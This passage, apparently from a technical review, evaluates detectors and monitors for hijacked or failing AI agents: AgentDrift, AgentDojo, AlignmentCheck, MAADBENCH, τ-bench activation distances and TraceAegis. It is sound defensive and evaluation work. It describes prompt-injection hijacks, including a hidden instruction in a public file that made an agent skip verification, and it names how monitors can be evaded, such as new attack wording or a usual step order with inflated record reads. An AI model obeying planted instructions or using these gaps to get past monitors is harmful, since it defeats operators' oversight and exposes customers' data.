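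To help the detectors handle unknown tools, the researchers trained them on sessions with missing tool information. For the neural network, they replaced a random 20% of the tool names with the unknown marker, a technique called dropout. Its false-positive rate then stayed between 5% and 7% at every level of coverage, and its AUROC with no known tools rose from 0.674 to 0.794. For the logistic regression, they added a second copy of the training sessions with all tool counts set to zero. But whichever of the five domains they removed, the detector that ignored tool names had a slightly higher AUROC than either retrained detector.

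Thresholds can fail even when a detector has no untrained inputs. The detector that used numerical representations of each step could place a new tool near familiar ones with similar names or descriptions. It still ranked sessions well in new domains, but its scores shifted. In three domains its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11%, and in the other two its recall fell to 35% and 62%.

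Resetting the threshold on 200 unlabelled sessions from the new domain helped only partly. It cut the false-positive rate of the detector with tool counts from 50–72% to 22–31%, while the recall of the unrepaired neural network fell to 12–27%. An operator can restore the intended number of alerts this way, but they may still be about the wrong sessions.

### From one benchmark to another

The third experiment tested whether detectors trained on AgentDrift could find hijacks in AgentDojo. For comparison, the researchers trained the same detectors on AgentDojo and tested them on user tasks left out of training.

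| Detector | Trained on AgentDrift | Trained on AgentDojo |
|---|---:|---:|
| Behavioural features | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| With tool counts | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| With tool order | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Representations of each step | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Words of the full text | 0.520 | 0.996 |

Every detector trained on AgentDrift did about as well as guessing when tested on AgentDojo. The last column shows that the hijacks in AgentDojo can be detected, so what the detectors learned from AgentDrift did not help them there.

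The word-based detector scored almost perfectly within AgentDojo because five fixed phrases from the attack texts occur in 99.6% of the hijacked sessions and in none of the harmless ones. A rule that only searched for these phrases would reach an AUROC of 0.998. The phrases also occur in 95% of the failed attacks, so the detector mainly identified planted text, whether or not the agent obeyed it. An attacker who wrote new text would avoid the phrases.

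The two benchmarks differ in their tools, attacks, tasks and definitions of a successful attack, and Abbasi and colleagues could not determine which difference caused the failure. They tested in only one direction, from synthetic sessions to recorded ones.

AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, did well on AgentDojo without training on either benchmark. It uses an LLM to judge, from the user's request and the agent's actions, whether the latest action serves a goal the user did not set. Its AUROC was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. These figures may be too high, because Meta had also evaluated the monitor's instructions on AgentDojo.

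Although the monitor ranked attacks well, most of its alerts were false when attacks were rare. At a 2% attack rate and with the monitor's own decision rule, precision on AgentDojo was about 10% with Llama and 32% with Claude. On AgentDrift it was 7% and 5%, respectively. The monitor also needs the user's prompt, which Salesforce, for example, does not inspect.

### Why laboratory scores fail in operation

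Sommer and Paxson explained the general difficulty in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), a critique of machine learning for network intrusion detection. Most machine learning assumes a closed world, in which the training examples cover everything the system will later have to classify. As Abbasi and colleagues note, Sommer and Paxson place anomaly-based intrusion detection outside this assumption. Handwritten digit recognition comes close to meeting it because the set of digits is fixed, but intrusion detection doesn't, because attackers devise new methods and customers give their agents new work.

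A benchmark has a fixed list of tools, a fixed share of attacks and a limited set of attack templates. A detector can score well by learning these regularities without learning what distinguishes a hijacked agent. Zavrak's content-free detector had an AUROC of 0.898 when training and test sessions shared tasks, but only 0.64 on unfamiliar tasks. Another detector that Zavrak cites, trained on 35,000 synthetic sessions, had a false-positive rate of 66.7% on harmless data.

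Baselines avoid part of this problem because they need no examples of attacks and come from the same tools and users that the detector will monitor. But detection still depends on future harmless sessions resembling past ones, and they won't when, for example, the agent closes the company's accounts for the first time. Only tests can establish whether attacks differ from the baseline at all.

### Nearest-neighbour and one-class methods on agents' mistakes

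MAADBENCH, from September 2026, tests several detectors of this kind on agent sessions, although the anomalies are mistakes rather than attacks. Ma and colleagues built virtual escape rooms in which a team of agents chooses a puzzle, finds the real clue among fakes, solves it and adjusts an instrument. The correct result of each step is known in advance, so software can label the mistakes without human judgement. The test used 17,180 actions by teams running on five language models, and about 20% of the actions were wrong.

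Some methods learned from an unlabelled mixture of correct and incorrect actions, while one-class methods learned only from correct actions. A one-class support vector machine, for example, draws a boundary around the normal examples and treats anything outside it as an anomaly. An autoencoder compresses each example and rebuilds it, on the assumption that it will rebuild unusual examples badly. The table also includes XGBoost, a supervised method that combines many decision trees and learned from labelled mistakes.

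| Method | Learned from | AUROC | F₁ |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Random scores | – | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Local outlier factor | Unlabelled mixture | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Nearest neighbours | Unlabelled mixture | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Isolation forest | Unlabelled mixture | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Autoencoder | Correct actions | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| One-class support vector machine | Correct actions | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| XGBoost | Labelled actions | 0.88 | 0.59 |

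The distance-based methods did poorly. Nearest neighbours ranked actions no better than chance, and the local outlier factor did worse than chance, meaning it tended to score correct actions as more unusual than mistakes.

The F₁ scores are slightly more encouraging. Ma and colleagues let each method flag as many actions as there were real mistakes, which makes precision, recall and F₁ about equal. By this measure, 24% of the actions flagged by nearest neighbours were mistakes, compared with 18% for random flagging. The method was therefore a little better than chance among the actions it ranked as most anomalous, which are the ones analysts see, even though its AUROC was no better than chance. However, an operator would not know the number of real mistakes, so they could not set the threshold this way.

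The choice of features probably explains much of the weakness. Each action had 384 numbers representing the meaning of the text so far, plus about a dozen for response times and amounts of text. Harmless differences in wording could easily affect the distance between actions more than the few numbers that reflected a mistake. Mistakes were also common enough to form groups, which reduces their distance from their nearest neighbours and can give them a low local outlier factor.

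The tests pooled all actions, regardless of which agent or language model produced them. The results are therefore evidence against applying standard distance methods to pooled text features, but only weak evidence about per-agent baselines of counts such as records read. The escape room task also involved no customer data, and an arithmetic error may not change any of the counts.

Labeling a few mistakes improved detection substantially. With labels for only 5% of the mistakes, DeepSAD, which learns to place normal actions close together and known mistakes further away, reached an AUROC of 0.80. An operator with even a few confirmed intrusions may therefore benefit from training a detector on them, provided future intrusions are similar.

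### Distance from past successful runs

A second study of failures comes closer to using a baseline, because its detector learns from one agent's past successes. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, from October 2026, uses τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline or a shop. A run succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. The main test has 660 runs by a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, of which 64 succeeded.

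The detector scores each step by the root mean square of the z-scores of the model's activations, with successful runs as the baseline. For step *t* this is

*z*ₜ = ‖(*h*ₜ − μ)/σ‖ / √*d*

where *h*ₜ is the list of activations, μ and σ are their means and standard deviations in successful runs, and *d* is the number of activations. The score of a run is that of its most unusual step. When scoring a successful run, the researchers left it out of the reference.

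| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---:|
| Distance of model activations | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Repeated loops | 0.670 |
| Transcript length | 0.640 |
| Distance of the text's meaning | 0.551 |
| LLM asked whether the run failed | 0.433 |

The detector outperformed every simple method it was compared with, but counting the steps in a run worked nearly as well. Failing runs tended to be longer, so part of the detector's performance could come from length alone. After the researchers removed the effect of transcript length, its AUROC fell to 0.679.

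The simple signals did not work reliably across tasks. Transcript length had an AUROC of 0.740 for the airline agent but 0.456 for the shop agent, whose failing runs were slightly shorter than its successful ones. Flagging long sessions would have helped analysts find the airline agent's failures but misled them about the shop agent. This supports using separate baselines for different tasks, at least for length.

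In a related test, the text signal's AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547 when a different model played the customer, although the agent was the same. The activation signal's AUROC rose slightly, from 0.781 to 0.810. A text-based baseline on a real platform could also become less accurate when a new group of customers starts using an agent.

The results remained stable with as few as five successful runs in the reference, and the signal was still useful when about 30% of the reference runs were unnoticed failures. Short baselines can still have high false-positive rates, because AUROC measures only how well the scores rank runs, not whether a threshold gives the intended rate. A reference built from one agent's runs did not work for another agent, so each deployment needs its own.

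Precision was low here too. At a threshold that flagged 10% of successful runs, 25% of alerts would be real failures if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did. Recall at that threshold works out to about 63%.

A rule that always names the last step is another useful comparison for detectors meant to find the step where a session went wrong. On three sets of τ-bench failures, this rule agreed with the label 67% to 96% of the time, which was better than the activation-based method and the LLM judges. Most of these agents had given up, and the labels place such failures near the end by convention. The researchers replayed the runs and could confirm a step that made success impossible in only 66 of 596 failures. On those 66, the rule did little better than guessing.

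The detector needs access to the model's activations. Most failures in this study are omissions, in which the agent stops too early. Activations might also reveal the extra actions of a hijacked agent, but this study did not test that.

### Rules built from normal sessions

TraceAegis also learns from normal sessions, but it produces rules instead of distances. Liu and colleagues developed it for agents with a recognisable workflow, such as the clinic agent.

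TraceAegis first arranges tools in levels by the order in which they occur in normal sessions. Two tools that can occur in either order, such as those for orthopaedics and psychiatry, share a level. It then splits each session into shorter units. A session in which the agent looks up symptoms, analyses the description and consults both departments becomes two units, each ending with a different department. An LLM combines units with the same tool sequence into a rule, such as that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.

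TraceAegis flags a new session if any of its units has an unfamiliar order. Otherwise it checks the conditions, so it can also catch the case of the misdirected patient with foot pain.

Liu and colleagues tested it on the clinic agent and on an agent that submits purchase requests for a car manufacturer. Half of the anomalies had an unfamiliar order of calls, and the other half had a familiar order but the wrong content. The table shows the results with the language model DeepSeek-V3, which also judged the sessions by itself for comparison.

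| Agent and method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clinic, language model alone | 94% | 78% |
| Clinic, TraceAegis | 97% | 96% |
| Purchasing, language model alone | 95% | 76% |
| Purchasing, TraceAegis | 93% | 93% |

When sessions were not split into units, the F₁ score for the clinic agent fell from 0.965 to 0.756, because the rules mixed conditions for several departments.

About half the test sessions were anomalies, so these precision figures would not hold on a real platform. They imply that TraceAegis flagged about 3% of normal clinic sessions and 7% of normal purchasing sessions. If 2% of sessions were anomalies, precision would fall to about 37% for the clinic agent and 21% for the purchasing agent. Most detectors in the AgentDrift test did worse, but the data differ too much for a fair ranking.

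TraceAegis was also tested outside a benchmark, when a technology company's own testers attacked an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities in five fixed stages. In one attack, a hidden instruction in a public file made the agent write its report before verifying the results. TraceAegis flagged 132 of 140 sessions with altered sequences, a recall of 94%. This shows that the method can detect testers' attacks on a working system, but recall does not measure how many false alerts the company would have received.

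A broken rule is easier to explain to an analyst than a Mahalanobis distance. But the method needs agents that do repetitive work, because a general assistant would produce too many legitimate sequences. Zavrak also lists the need for labelled templates for each scenario as a drawback. The rules cover order and conditions but not amounts, so a hijacked invoice agent that followed its usual steps but read 4,096 records instead of 32 could pass. A distance from the agent's baseline would catch that, so the two methods complement each other.

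Mistakes in the training history are harder to undo than they are with a rolling average. By design, new sessions can add relationships between tools but cannot invalidate earlier ones. If a hijacked session enters the history unnoticed, the detector may keep accepting its sequence until someone rebuilds the rules.

### The missing comparison of baselines

None of these studies tests the central claim behind Salesforce's detector, that a baseline for each agent is better than user baselines alone. A limited search found no published test that compares per-user, per-agent and pooled baselines on the same agent sessions. Shavit's experiment with 12 invented users comes closest, but it compared the current session with the user's history and had no per-agent baselines.

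Existing benchmarks are poorly suited to the comparison. AgentDojo's recordings are of separate tasks and don't include a long history for each user. AgentDrift assigns every session a user, a company and a set of contacts, but it may not give each user their own habits. When Abbasi and colleagues tested their detectors on assigned identities that weren't in the training data, none did measurably worse.

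A platform could run the comparison on its own logs, with perhaps 90 days of sessions that identify the user, the agent and the organisation. It would build the baselines from the first 60 days, set the thresholds on the next 15, and test the detector on the last 15. Every version of the detector should use the same features, distance formula and alert budget, such as 30 false alerts a day, so that only the history behind the baseline differs.

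Testers would then stage attacks using accounts and copies of agents that have real histories. In some attacks, a tester would take over another employee's account. In others, planted text would make an agent add one or two calls to its normal work. The team should report the two groups separately, because an average across both would depend on how many attacks of each kind the testers happened to stage.

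The team should run the test twice, once with all the available history and once with the same number of past sessions for every user and agent. If the agent baseline is better only in the first run, its advantage comes from having more data. If it is also better in the second, agents are more predictable than their users. If a pooled baseline does equally well, the platform wouldn't need to keep thousands of separate ones.

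Because each version scores the same attacks, only the attacks on which two versions disagree help to separate them. If the agent baseline alone catches *a* attacks and the user baseline alone catches *b*, the standard test for such pairs is

*z* = (*a* − *b*) / √(*a* + *b*)

With 200 staged attacks, *a* = 40 and *b* = 20, *z* is about 2.6, and a difference this large would occur by chance about once in 100 tests. With 50 attacks and the same proportions, *z* is 1.3, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The attacks also have to differ from one another, because 200 copies of the same export provide little more information than one.

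The test should compare the detector with a simple method, such as flagging the sessions with the most calls. On τ-bench, counting steps worked nearly as well as a much more elaborate detector, and a per-agent baseline that can't beat a simple count isn't worth maintaining. The operator should also report what share of the test calls used tools absent from the baseline period, and how many of the harmless sessions were unusual, such as month-end exports. Operators of other platforms need both figures to judge whether to expect similar results.
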